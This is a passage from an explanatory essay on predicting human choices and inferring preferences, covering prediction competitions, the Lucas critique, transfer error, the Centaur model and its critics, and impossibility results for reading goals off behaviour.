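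The difference was greatest when one option was clearly better. In nearly all such problems, 84 to 100 percent of people in the laboratory chose the better option, compared with 62 to 97 percent online. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers were choosing more carelessly. The workers earned 75 cents plus a tenth of their winnings from one randomly selected problem, which may have given them little reason to concentrate.

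To test the idea, they took the network trained on the laboratory data and added two kinds of noise. They assumed that some online workers guess at random, and that the rest choose as laboratory participants would, except that the logarithm of their odds of choosing an option is multiplied by a constant less than 1. Under the Boltzmann rule, this multiplication is the same as lowering β. In the best fit, 27.6 percent of the workers were guessing and the constant for the rest was 0.62. If 95 percent of people in the laboratory choose the better option, the odds are 19 to 1, and multiplying their logarithm by 0.62 lowers the share to about 86 percent among the workers who aren't guessing. Including the guessers, half of whom choose the better option by luck, lowers the overall share to 76 percent.

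With these two numbers, the network's typical error on the online data fell from about 16 to 12 percentage points, closing more than half the gap between its error and that of a network trained on those data. On this account, the groups differed mostly in how carefully they chose, and they may have wanted the same things.

Carelessness may also have affected the ranking of theories. The 1979 version of prospect theory allows a preference for a plainly worse gamble, which the 1992 version rules out. If online workers often picked such gambles because they weren't paying attention, the older version would have gained an advantage for reasons that have little to do with how people weigh probabilities. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with 1,000 more problems and new participants, but this doesn't rule out carelessness if the new participants were equally careless.

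### Using a theory as the starting point

Researchers can also use a theory to reduce the amount of human data a neural network needs. Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 problems like those in the 2015 competition and used BEAST to predict what people would choose in each. They then trained a network to reproduce those predictions, which gave it what they call a cognitive model prior. Finally, they trained it on the few real choices available, in very small steps so that it would keep what it had learned from BEAST.

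On the 2015 problems, this network's predictions were typically off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST. Its mean squared error was 24 percent lower than that of the best earlier model. On the 2018 problems, its error was 16 percent lower than the competition winner's. The network did this without any measures designed by psychologists, because it had already learned the theory from the artificial data.

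The benefit of starting from BEAST shrank as human data accumulated. With 1 percent of the training problems from the large online dataset, the network that started from BEAST was off by about 13 points, while one that started from random settings was off by about 20. With all the training data, the two performed almost identically. Starting from BEAST seems to have substituted for human data on several thousand problems.

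Later work gives theory a larger role. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, tested the winning model from 2018, now called BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. They report that it predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioural models. They also find that a theory can improve predictions when data are plentiful, even if it predicts poorly by itself.

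This result is compatible with the vanishing benefit that Bourgin and colleagues found, because the two methods use the theory differently. A network that begins as a copy of BEAST can depart from it during training, whereas BEAST-GB uses the theory's prediction as an input for every new problem and only has to learn when to correct it. The corrections can also show where the theory is wrong, and Plonsky and colleagues used BEAST-GB to improve BEAST.

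### The case for prediction competitions

Most researchers still use prospect theory, which is puzzling if BEAST predicts choices so much better. Erev and colleagues note that citations of the theory's original papers kept rising after the results of the first competition appeared in 2017. They suspect peer review is partly responsible, because reviewers tend to favour work that shares their assumptions.

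They illustrate the problem with a game. Each researcher chooses either a safe project, with a payoff of 7 or 1, or a risky one, with a payoff of 20 or 0. The higher and lower payoffs are equally likely, but the researcher gets the lower one if either of two colleagues acting as reviewers has chosen differently. When everyone works on safe projects, the average payoff is 4 and anyone who switches alone gets 0, so nobody has a reason to switch, although everyone would average 10 if they all switched together.

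In a competition, by contrast, entrants can assume whatever they like, because only the accuracy of their predictions counts. Erev and colleagues propose that journal editors should sometimes accept a paper on the condition that its authors organise such a competition.

The game shows how conformity could slow a field's progress, but its payoffs are invented, so it cannot show that this happened in research on choice. The competition results are better evidence, though Erev helped to develop BEAST and to organise both contests, and the organisers decided what kinds of problem to include. Many of the problems involved feedback, which BEAST was built to handle. But entrants in 2018 submitted their code before anyone outside the organising team had seen the test problems, and BEAST also did better than prospect theory on choices people made without feedback.

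Erev and colleagues consider the defence that prospect theory is meant more to help us understand choices than to predict them. They see some merit in this, but doubt that we can learn much from deeply understanding models that consistently predict poorly. They think researchers still use prospect theory because they have spent years learning to work with it and would need new skills to replace it. They compare these researchers to a typist who has tried to learn touch-typing but still looks at the keyboard, because he hasn't found a method that works better for him.

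Their doubt is not decisive against prospect theory, which is 95 percent complete for the simple lotteries in Zurich and whose main patterns have reappeared in many countries. Erev and colleagues also agree that accuracy is not enough, since a complicated algorithm could win a competition without anyone learning much about the mind. They suggest a second kind of contest, in which entrants describe their model on a single page. Judges who have read only that page then try to work out what the model would predict for new problems. A model scores best if the judges can anticipate its predictions and those predictions match what people do.

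Such a contest would reward clarity, but it would still compare models only by the choices they predict. Suppose a woman takes the certain 3 points over the 80 percent chance of 4. According to BEAST, she may have chosen the 3 because she happened to imagine the worst outcome, and she might choose differently after imagining a few more. Prospect theory could predict her choice equally well, but someone who treats its curves as part of her preferences would conclude that she wants the certainty.

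## Which kind of model holds up in situations not yet observed?

The prediction contests judged models on new problems, but these came from the same source as the problems used to build the models. Governments and firms usually have a harder task, because they want to know how people will respond to a tax, a grant or a product that doesn't exist yet. A model that predicts very well in familiar conditions can still fail at this.

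### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why this happens. He was writing about the large statistical models that forecasters used for national economies, which had roughly the form

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a new policy, economists put it into the formula and left θ as it was. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, and that sensible decisions depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore changes θ.

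Many of the models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. Lucas described an economy in which this would look true without being true. A baker sees the price of bread rise, but can't tell whether people want more bread, which is a reason to bake more, or whether all prices are rising, which isn't. She assumes a bit of both and bakes somewhat more. If all sellers reason like this, then

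output = normal output + b · (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent. Output is 1 percent above normal in years when inflation reaches 4 percent and 1 percent below normal when it falls to zero. An economist who plots these figures finds that output reliably rises with inflation. But if the government holds inflation at 4 percent every year, sellers come to expect it and output returns to normal. The value of b can also change. If general inflation becomes more erratic, sellers learn to attribute most price changes to it and respond to them less.

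Such errors can be large. Lucas compared an investment tax credit that firms expect to last forever with one that they expect to disappear almost at once. With interest at 14 percent and depreciation at 15 percent, the temporary credit stimulated about seven times as much investment as the permanent one, since firms have a reason to buy before it ends. For a credit that typically lasts a year and returns after five, the ratio to the permanent credit was about 4.5.

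Lucas granted that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating them often and correcting for recent errors, and they made little use of data from before 1947. He took this as a sign that the parameters θ drift. A forecaster can track a slow drift for a few months without knowing how a change of policy would alter θ, so good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can evaluate policies. Anyone who judges a theory by its predictions, as Friedman advised, therefore has to check whether those predictions covered a change of policy.

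Lucas proposed modelling how θ depends on policy, which requires something more basic that stays the same when policy changes. In the baker example, this is how easily sellers can shift work from one year to another. In the Danish study of car taxes, it was what car owners want. Lucas's argument doesn't show that such things are stable, or that a modeller has measured them correctly. He also thought this approach would work only for policies that people understand, and that no conceivable model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced changes.

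### Transfer error

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, proposed a way to test whether theories hold up better in new conditions. They estimate a model on data from one domain, such as one group of participants, and use it to predict the data from another. The model's transfer error is its average error in the second domain. Because some domains are harder to predict than others, they also divide this error by the lowest error that any of the compared models achieves when fitted directly to the second domain. A ratio of 1 means the two errors are equal, and a ratio of 2 means the transfer error is twice as large.

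They collected valuations of two-outcome lotteries from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. They compared expected utility theory and prospect theory with two models trained on data. The first, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees. The second, kernel regression, predicts a lottery's value from the values of similar lotteries.

When training and test data came from the same group, both data-trained models had lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times. Andrews and colleagues then estimated each model on one group and tested it on another, for every pair of groups. In the middle 90 percent of cases, prospect theory's score ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 and the random forest's from 1.02 to 6.42. The forest was sometimes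 much worse than prospect theory but rarely much better.

The random forest had trouble only when the lotteries changed, not when the country did. Thirty of the groups came from a single study in 30 countries, in which nearly everyone had valued the same 27 lotteries, and among these groups the models' transfer errors were almost indistinguishable. This counts against the explanation that flexible models transfer badly because they learn the peculiarities of one group of people. So does prospect theory's low restrictiveness score for such lotteries, which shows that it is flexible too.

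Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case. Suppose the training data contain a single observation, that people value an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. A decision tree trained on this predicts 3 dollars for every lottery. A power utility function can fit the same valuation, with α at about 0.58. Now suppose the test lottery pays 20 dollars with a 10 percent chance and 10 dollars otherwise. The tree still predicts 3 dollars, which is less than the worst payoff, while the utility function predicts just under 11 dollars.

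The real data showed a similar pattern. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the odds varied. When one of these groups supplied the training data, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when the training data came from one of the other groups. The gap between the models also narrowed when they were trained on three groups instead of one. More varied data can therefore partly make up for the lack of a theory, but more data of the same kind can't. Tuning the data-trained models to predict better within a group made them predict worse in other groups.

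These tests cover only part of Lucas's problem. They treat each new group as another draw from the same pool of experiments, but the periods before and after a policy change differ systematically. Andrews and colleagues note that their method could extend to policy changes if economists had data from before and after many past changes.

### Paying families to send children to school

*Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to a real policy decision. It considers a hypothetical planner in Morocco who has to decide which children's families should receive money for sending them to school. The planner has the results of an experiment with such grants in Mexico and data on Moroccan families who received nothing. The paper compares four methods of choosing whom to cover based on this information, using a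 real experiment in Morocco to assess how well each method's choices would have worked.

Gechter and colleagues valued an extra year of schooling at about 1,000 dollars. A grant for a six-year-old costs 90 dollars a year, or 0.09 of a school year, so it is worthwhile only if

0.91 · (chance of enrolment with the grant) − (chance without it) ≥ 0

If 95 percent of six-year-olds would go to school anyway, the grant fails this test even if it brings in all the rest.

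The simplest method assumed that the average effect for each age and sex would be the same in Morocco as in Mexico. Under this method, only 13 percent of children would get grants, leaving out the younger ones, who nearly all attended school already. A random forest, which searched for finer differences among Mexican families, would have led to more grants. The extra grants would have raised enrolment by another percentage point but cost more than the gain was worth. Gechter and colleagues suspect that the forest had learned quirks of how the Mexican programme was run.

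The other two methods used models of how families choose. One of them, adapted from work by Todd and Wolpin, can predict the effect of a school grant using data only from families who never received one. Suppose a family has 200 dollars a month, a child could earn 30, and the grant pays 10 if the child goes to school. The family will have 210 dollars if the child goes to school and 230 if the child works. A family with an income of 210 and a child who could earn 20 faces the same choice without a grant, so its behaviour indicates what the first family would do. The method assumes that families with different incomes and child wages are alike in how much they value schooling.

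Despite this ingenious use of theory, the policy chosen using the model did only slightly better than giving every child a grant. The model let the data determine how enrolment varies with income and wages, and the resulting estimates were too erratic. The simple averages by age and sex and a more restrictive model of families who plan ahead gave the best results, although the two led to rather different policies.

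This study only partly supports the claim Liang cites it for, that models based on economic theory give better advice in new places than data-trained models do. One of the two economic models did badly, and a method with no theory of choice was among the best. Both failures came from too much flexibility. Gechter and colleagues call the findings preliminary because they rest on a single pair of countries.

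### Games designed to defeat a theory

Theories can also fail in new situations, and laboratory data may not reveal this weakness because researchers choose which problems to test. One example is the Level-1 model of how people make their first move in an unfamiliar game. It assumes that a player treats every move by the opponent as equally likely and picks the action with the highest average payoff.

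| Your action | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays middle | Opponent plays right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.67 |

The model predicts A here, though a player who dislikes risk may well prefer B, which always pays something.

The Level-1 model predicted first moves in existing experiments very well. To find out whether this success depended on the choice of games, Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, trained an algorithm to estimate the model's accuracy from a game's payoffs. They used it to pick out new games in which the model was likely to fail, then recruited people to play them. The Level-1 model predicted moves in these games poorly, but the moves still followed consistent patterns, which another model explained better.

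As described earlier, adding risk aversion improved the Level-1 model of how people play games. The change introduced one parameter, chosen because people could understand it. According to Liang, the revised model has since predicted play well in games that had no part in the parameter's discovery, including in a separate analysis by Külpmann and Kuzmics in 2022.

In the generated games, Fudenberg and Liang got still better predictions from a hybrid that uses a decision tree to select one of two economic models for each game. Games chosen to make a theory fail show that good results on a laboratory's usual problems can exaggerate how widely the theory applies, though they don't show how often it fails in ordinary games.

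### Lotteries described in words

Most theories of risky choice take numbers as input, while people outside the laboratory often have to rely on descriptions. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) studied choices made without numbers, using 1,000 pairs of lotteries that a language model had described in words. About 31 people chose between the lotteries in each pair.

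Words can make a plainly worse option attractive. One choice was between 1 for certain and a gamble that paid 5 with a 23 percent chance and 2 otherwise. The gamble always paid more, so nobody who saw these numbers would have a reason to take the 1. But the descriptions presented the first option as consistent, with no chance of a surprisingly high reward, and the second as suited to people who seek the excitement of a larger gain, so a cautious person reading them could reasonably choose the first.

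Marantz and Plonsky trained models on 900 pairs and tested them on the other 100. Some of the models used BEAST, the theory behind the best predictions for numerical lotteries. In one version, a language model read each description and judged which option each of BEAST's mechanisms would favour, for instance which was better in the worst case. In another, the language model answered as a participant with a personality based on one of the theory's assumptions. Marantz and Plonsky also trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o further on choices that BEAST had predicted.

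| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on the descriptions and real choices between numerical lotteries | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o trained on the descriptions | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o trained on the descriptions and BEAST's predictions | 11.1 |
| Language model answering as a participant | 13.0 |
| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 14.8 |
| Features based on BEAST | 19.9 |

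Theory made the predictions worse in every comparison, though the extra training on BEAST's predictions made them only very slightly worse. The order was reversed on numerical lotteries, where BEAST-GB was typically off by 9.7 points and GPT-4o by 10.2.

BEAST may still describe what people do once they have formed an impression of the odds and payoffs. It doesn't explain how they get that impression from a sentence, so the language model had to supply one, and any mistakes the model made there counted against the theory. Real choices between numerical lotteries helped GPT-4o a little, which suggests that the two kinds of choice have something in common. The test set was small, and Marantz and Plonsky tried only one theory, BEAST.

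### Centaur

GPT-4o had learned to predict one kind of choice. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover much of experimental psychology with a single model called Centaur. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose, for a total of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict those choices, adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

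The first test used experiments Centaur had been trained on, but with new participants. Centaur received everything a participant had seen and chosen so far and had to predict the next choice. It did better than the original Llama, and it beat specialised cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did in three further tests that differed from the training data. One gave a familiar task a new story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Another offered three options in a task that had always offered two. The third used logical reasoning questions, which the training experiments had not included. These tests span a wider range of tasks than any theory of risky choice is meant to cover, although giving a task a new story is a much smaller change than introducing a new tax in an economy.

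Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, replied that a model can predict choices in such data without resembling the mind that made them. When they tested Centaur's short-term memory, it could recall as many as 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. A theory of memory would have included some limit, but Centaur had none, even though it had learned from thousands of people with limited memories.

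Other critics asked what Centaur's predictions depend on. People's choices in a long experiment form patterns that have little to do with the task. If a participant repeats her previous answer 80 percent of the time, for example, a model can predict 80 percent of her answers without knowing the question. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, reported that a model trained only on the choices, without the task descriptions, could still predict many of them well.

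In one condition of *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the task instructions with an order to always answer with the letter J. A person who read this would press J. Centaur predicted the original participants' choices less accurately than before, which shows that it makes some use of instructions, but on some tasks it still predicted them better than the cognitive models did.

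One result from Binz and colleagues is harder to explain by copying. They ran Centaur through a whole gambling task with no human choices to continue, and both its winnings and its way of exploring unfamiliar options were similar to people's. It had evidently learned something about how people play such games. But the test with changed instructions is closer to what Lucas had in mind, because the rules were new and only the old patterns of choice were left to go on. Like the forecaster who follows a drifting θ, a model that relies on those patterns can predict the next choice from the last few, but it can't be trusted to show what people would do under different rules.

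### Turning predictions back into theories

Researchers can also use an accurate but opaque model to find a theory that people can understand. Liang describes work by Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita on a game that the same players repeat many times. The leading theory of how players learn was only about 30 percent complete, so it missed most of what could be predicted. The researchers examined which information the data-trained models relied on and found that players mentally sorted the available actions into two classes. A player who had recently used an action was less likely to choose another from the same class. When the researchers added this habit to the theory, it predicted as well as the best algorithm.

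Ludwig and Mullainathan used a similar idea to study how judges decide whom to detain before trial. They trained an algorithm to predict the decisions from photographs of defendants, then generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the predicted chance of detention. People described the differences between the faces, and from these descriptions the researchers learned that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced. This finding is about judges' decisions rather than their goals, because a judge may favour well-groomed defendants without wishing to.

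In both cases, people had to recognise and name the pattern. Binz and colleagues gave part of this work to a language model. They gave it data from an experiment in which people chose between two products using several experts' ratings, and asked it to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers wrote this as a formula, then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the formula had not. Some people had followed the most reliable expert even when the majority disagreed. A revised formula that combined the two rules predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

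Liang warns that language models learn from the existing literature and so may propose mostly what researchers already know. The two rules for choosing products do resemble heuristics that psychologists described long before. But a formula this short has an advantage over Centaur even when the two predict equally well. A researcher can work out what it implies for a panel with more experts, or for one whose most reliable member has just been replaced, and then test whether people behave that way.

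## Can goals be read off behaviour without assumptions about how people decide?

Judges' decisions alone cannot show whether their leniency towards well-groomed defendants is a preference or a mistake. More generally, even if we knew what a person would do in every possible situation, we could not work out what they want without assuming something about how wants lead to actions.

### Planners and reward functions

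Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, prove this in a simple form. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and all of their biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

p(R) = π

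To rule out a shortage of data, they assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching for longer would teach the observer nothing.

Take a woman who always orders cake when a café offers cake or fruit. At least three pairs are compatible with her behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
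| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Orders cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake |

All three predict her orders perfectly. But a friend who wants to please her should bring cake if the first is true, should bring fruit if the second is, and can bring either if the third is.

The same construction works for any behaviour. An observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, or reverse the signs and assume a planner that minimises reward. A planner that ignores rewards is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone can't rule out any of them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after earlier results showing that no search method beats the others on all problems.

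They also show how badly a machine acting on a person's behalf could do because of this ignorance. Its regret is the most reward it could have earned for the person minus the reward it did earn. Suppose that under some reward function R the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −10, and that no other reward function has a wider range. A machine whose policy earns 4 under R has a regret of 6 if R is the person's goal. If the goal is −R, the same policy earns −4 and the best policy earns 10, so the regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for every policy, so one of them is always at least 10, half the largest possible regret. Observing the person can't lower this bound, because anything they do is compatible with both R and −R.

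This result is about the worst case. It doesn't imply that people who always order cake are as likely to hate it as to love it. Nobody would take the second and third rows of the table seriously, but the result leaves open our reason for rejecting them.

### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Scientists often use simplicity to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the conference version of the same work, that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

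In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. One short instruction therefore turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. A few more instructions turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the three pairs in the cake example. For the third pair, they define a planner that ignores the rewards and always gives this policy. All three pairs are therefore almost as simple as any compatible pair can be.

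If a planner p and a reward function R are compatible with someone's behaviour, so are −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Even if we found the correct account of a person, an account with the opposite goals would fit the same behaviour and be about as simple.

The length of these instructions depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude these languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the steps above are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

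Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, though this is a conjecture. A correct account of a person has to state how far each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correct account has to separate this distortion from people's preferences, but a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce the prices without doing so. People also disagree about what counts as a distortion. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais problem in 1974, participants differed over which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the correct pair contains information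 that the behaviour doesn't.

The conjecture could be wrong, because people may form wants and pursue them imperfectly, and the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may work the same way. The correct pair would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, so simplicity would barely separate them. Even then, simplicity wouldn't distinguish the person's goals from their opposites, because a program that searches for the lowest number is as short as one that searches for the highest.

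### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this agreement that people share what the two call normative assumptions, which go beyond a preference for simplicity and were not learned from observation. These assumptions concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as nearly rational behaviour, and observing a person's behaviour cannot establish them.

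One example is the assumption that people don't systematically do the opposite of what they want, which rules out the planner that orders cake because the woman dislikes it. Modellers who use the Boltzmann rule make this assumption implicitly when they take β to be positive. Choices determine only the product of β and the differences in value, so a negative β with reversed values would fit any data equally well.

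Which planners to consider is another normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred preferences and biases together from simulated agents walking to restaurants. The method performed well, but it considered only six planners, none of them perverse. Even with this restriction, some results had the form "either the choices are very noisy or the agent doesn't foresee its own inconsistency".

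The word "normative" suggests a value judgement, and the two researchers compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be deduced from what is. But if wants are real states of mind, as Dietrich and List believe, some of these assumptions may be ordinary hypotheses about how minds work, which evidence other than behaviour might support.

### What economists have to fix

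Economists encountered a similar problem in dynamic discrete choice, which estimates goals from sequences of choices. These models attribute apparent errors to hidden tastes, which rules out perverse planners but still leaves many possible reward functions.

Goals can't be read off behaviour alone because there are more unknowns than observed quantities. Suppose a person repeatedly faces one of two situations and has two possible actions in each. An economist observes two numbers, the probability of taking the first action in each situation. But there are nine unknowns: four rewards, four probabilities that describe what the person expects each action to lead to, and the discount factor γ.

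Rawat and Rust describe a trivial reward function that fits any behaviour by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability. Like the first row of the cake table, it only restates the behaviour. If a commuter takes the bus on 80 percent of days and drives on the rest, the bus gets log 0.8, about −0.22, and the car gets log 0.2, about −1.61. The Boltzmann rule with β at 1 turns these rewards back into 80 and 20 percent. Under these rewards, the future is worth exactly zero whatever she does, so she has no reason to plan.

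More plausible alternatives can fit the behaviour equally well. Suppose studying has a value of −2 to a student this year but leads to a job worth 10 next year. With γ at 0.9, studying is worth 0.9 · 10 − 2 = 7 in total. Another student enjoys studying, at a value of 7, and gets nothing from the job. The two behave identically until employers stop hiring graduates. Studying is then worth −2 to the first student and still 7 to the second, so an economist who mistook one for the other would mispredict how that student responds.

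The general rule is that the data can't distinguish a reward function from

reward + γ · (expected h of the next situation) − (h of the present situation)

where h assigns any number to each situation. In the example, h is 10 for having the job and 0 otherwise, which moves the value of the job back to the year of study.

To recover the rewards, economists usually fix γ in advance, assume a particular distribution for the hidden tastes, and assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They must also either restrict the form of the reward function or fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation. In the case with two situations and two actions, anchoring leaves two unknown rewards to estimate from two observed probabilities. The observed odds give the difference in value between the actions, and the anchor fixes the level. For example, Lee and colleagues (2026), in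 a study of serialised fiction described by Rawat and Rust, set the reward of abandoning a serial to zero. If an anchor is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, although the model still fits the behaviour perfectly.

Economists can sometimes estimate γ as well. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that choices determine γ if people's beliefs match the true probabilities and the rewards satisfy certain restrictions. For instance, if an economist knows that two situations offer the same rewards now but lead to different futures, any difference in how people behave in them shows how much weight they give to the future.

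Another solution is to watch people in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different consequences determines the rewards, apart from an added constant. An experimenter could tell the two students apart by removing the job. But the proof assumes we know how people turn rewards into choices. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that if we don't, observing people in many environments need not help, because someone with the opposite goals who always chooses the worst option by those goals can behave exactly like a rational person in all of them.

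### Mistakes and preferences in welfare economics

An economist who assumes that people's beliefs match the true probabilities can't discover that someone has misjudged the odds. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices can reveal some of these mistakes if the economist instead makes an assumption about preferences.

Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads three times in a row, and a woman chooses a ticket that pays 10 dollars if the next toss is tails over one that pays 11 dollars if it is heads. If she values money equally whichever way the coin lands, her choice reveals that she thinks tails is more likely than heads. Because the coin is fair, that belief is wrong, and she has chosen a smaller prize with no better chance of winning.

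Without the assumption, an economist could say she enjoys winning on tails. The assumption is easy to accept for a coin but less so for a football match. A fan who backs her own team at poor odds may overestimate its chances, or she may get more pleasure from money won on a day when the team wins. Savage's derivation of beliefs from bets needed the same assumption.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to rank options for a person without separating her mistakes from her preferences. In their approach, option x is better for her than y if she never chooses y when x is also available, however the offer is worded and whenever she receives it. If her choice between x and y varies with such circumstances, the method does not rank them.

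Under the loss-aversion model, the choice of the woman with the mug depends on her expectations for any sum between about 3.34 and 7.50 dollars. An economist who follows Bernheim and Rangel can conclude that the mug is worth something in that range to her, without deciding whether the feeling of loss is a mistake. This is useful, but it doesn't help an adviser who has to recommend either the mug or 6 dollars. Such ranges widen as a person's choices depend more on circumstances.

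The method also treats a consistent mistake as a preference. If the woman with the coin always takes the worse ticket, the method counts it as the better one for her. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to disregard choices in which a person has clearly misread the situation. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping in front of a car in this case doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit. Evidence about attention or perception can support such exclusions, but economists still have to decide which failures disqualify a choice, which is the question the method was supposed to avoid.

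### A wish for fewer options

Temptation is a case in which one kind of choice reveals nothing about a conflict and another kind reveals it clearly. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studies a 2001 model by Gul and Pesendorfer, the defenders of mindless economics. In the model, a person first chooses a menu, for example by choosing a restaurant, and later chooses a dish from it. Each dish has a commitment utility c, its value to someone who had no alternative, and a temptation utility t. At the table she orders the dish with the highest c + t. Beforehand, she values a menu at

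U(menu) = (highest c + t on the menu) − (highest t on the menu)

The subtraction makes a tempting dish costly even if she manages to resist it. Compare a dieter with someone who just likes cake.

| | Salad: c, t | Cake: c, t | Order if both are available | Value of a menu with only salad | Value of a menu with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieter | 5, 0 | 2, 4 | Cake | 5 | 2 |
| Cake lover | 5, 0 | 6, 0 | Cake | 5 | 6 |

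For both people, c + t is 5 for salad and 6 for cake, so both order cake. But the dieter prefers a restaurant that doesn't serve cake, and the cake lover prefers one that does. Milli proves that for any record of what someone ate, another set of preferences fits equally well and ranks the dishes by commitment utility in the opposite order. The proof reverses c and then adjusts t so that c + t stays the same for every dish, much as Mindermann and Armstrong reverse the goals and the planner together.

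Choices between menus remove the ambiguity. The dieter's ranking of "only salad", "only cake" and "both" shows which dish she would order and which tempts her more. Ten dishes make 1,023 possible menus, but these have at most 55 different values, because a menu's value depends only on the dish she would order and the most tempting dish. Milli gives a procedure that uses this to learn a person's whole ranking of menus. The number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of dishes, whereas the number of menus doubles with each new dish.

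This result supports Gul and Pesendorfer's view that economists can study an inner conflict using choices alone. It depends on people feeling no temptation when they choose the menu, which may be false of someone who picks a restaurant while hungry. Taking c as the person's goal also requires judging that what she wants at home matters more than what she wants at the table. Most people would agree in the dieter's case, but they might not if she avoided cake because of an eating disorder, even though her choices between menus could be the same.

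### Unlimited data and evidence of thinking

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues less formally for a similar conclusion about data. He imagines unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because real observers have much less to work with, and he considers it wide open.

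Christiano points out that researchers usually choose between models by their accuracy. A perfectly accurate model of a doctor would let a machine prescribe exactly what the doctor prescribes, including the wrong drugs. To do better than the doctor, the machine needs an account of which decisions are mistakes, and researchers can't choose that account by how well it predicts the doctor's decisions. Simple assumptions about error are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving somewhere, where people behave almost rationally. Christiano doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He suspects that a full description of human error would be as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour, and that progress in cognitive science may show that the question of what counts as an error has no well-defined answer.

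Milli gives an invented example in which the more accurate model leads to worse inferences. People have one of two goals and take one of three actions. Of the three people with the first goal, two take action 1 and one takes action 2. Of the six with the second goal, two take action 2 and four take action 3. One model matches these frequencies exactly, while a rival swaps the frequencies of actions 2 and 3 for people with the second goal, which makes the observed actions only a quarter as probable. Only action 2 leaves any doubt about a person's goal. An observer who starts by assuming that the goals are equally common will conclude from the accurate model that someone who takes action 2 is equally likely to have either. With the inaccurate model, the observer will conclude that the second goal is twice as likely, which is correct for these nine people. The inaccurate model gives the better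 inference only because its error cancels the observer's error in assuming that the goals are equally common, when the second is twice as common. In practice, though, observers seldom know how common each goal is.

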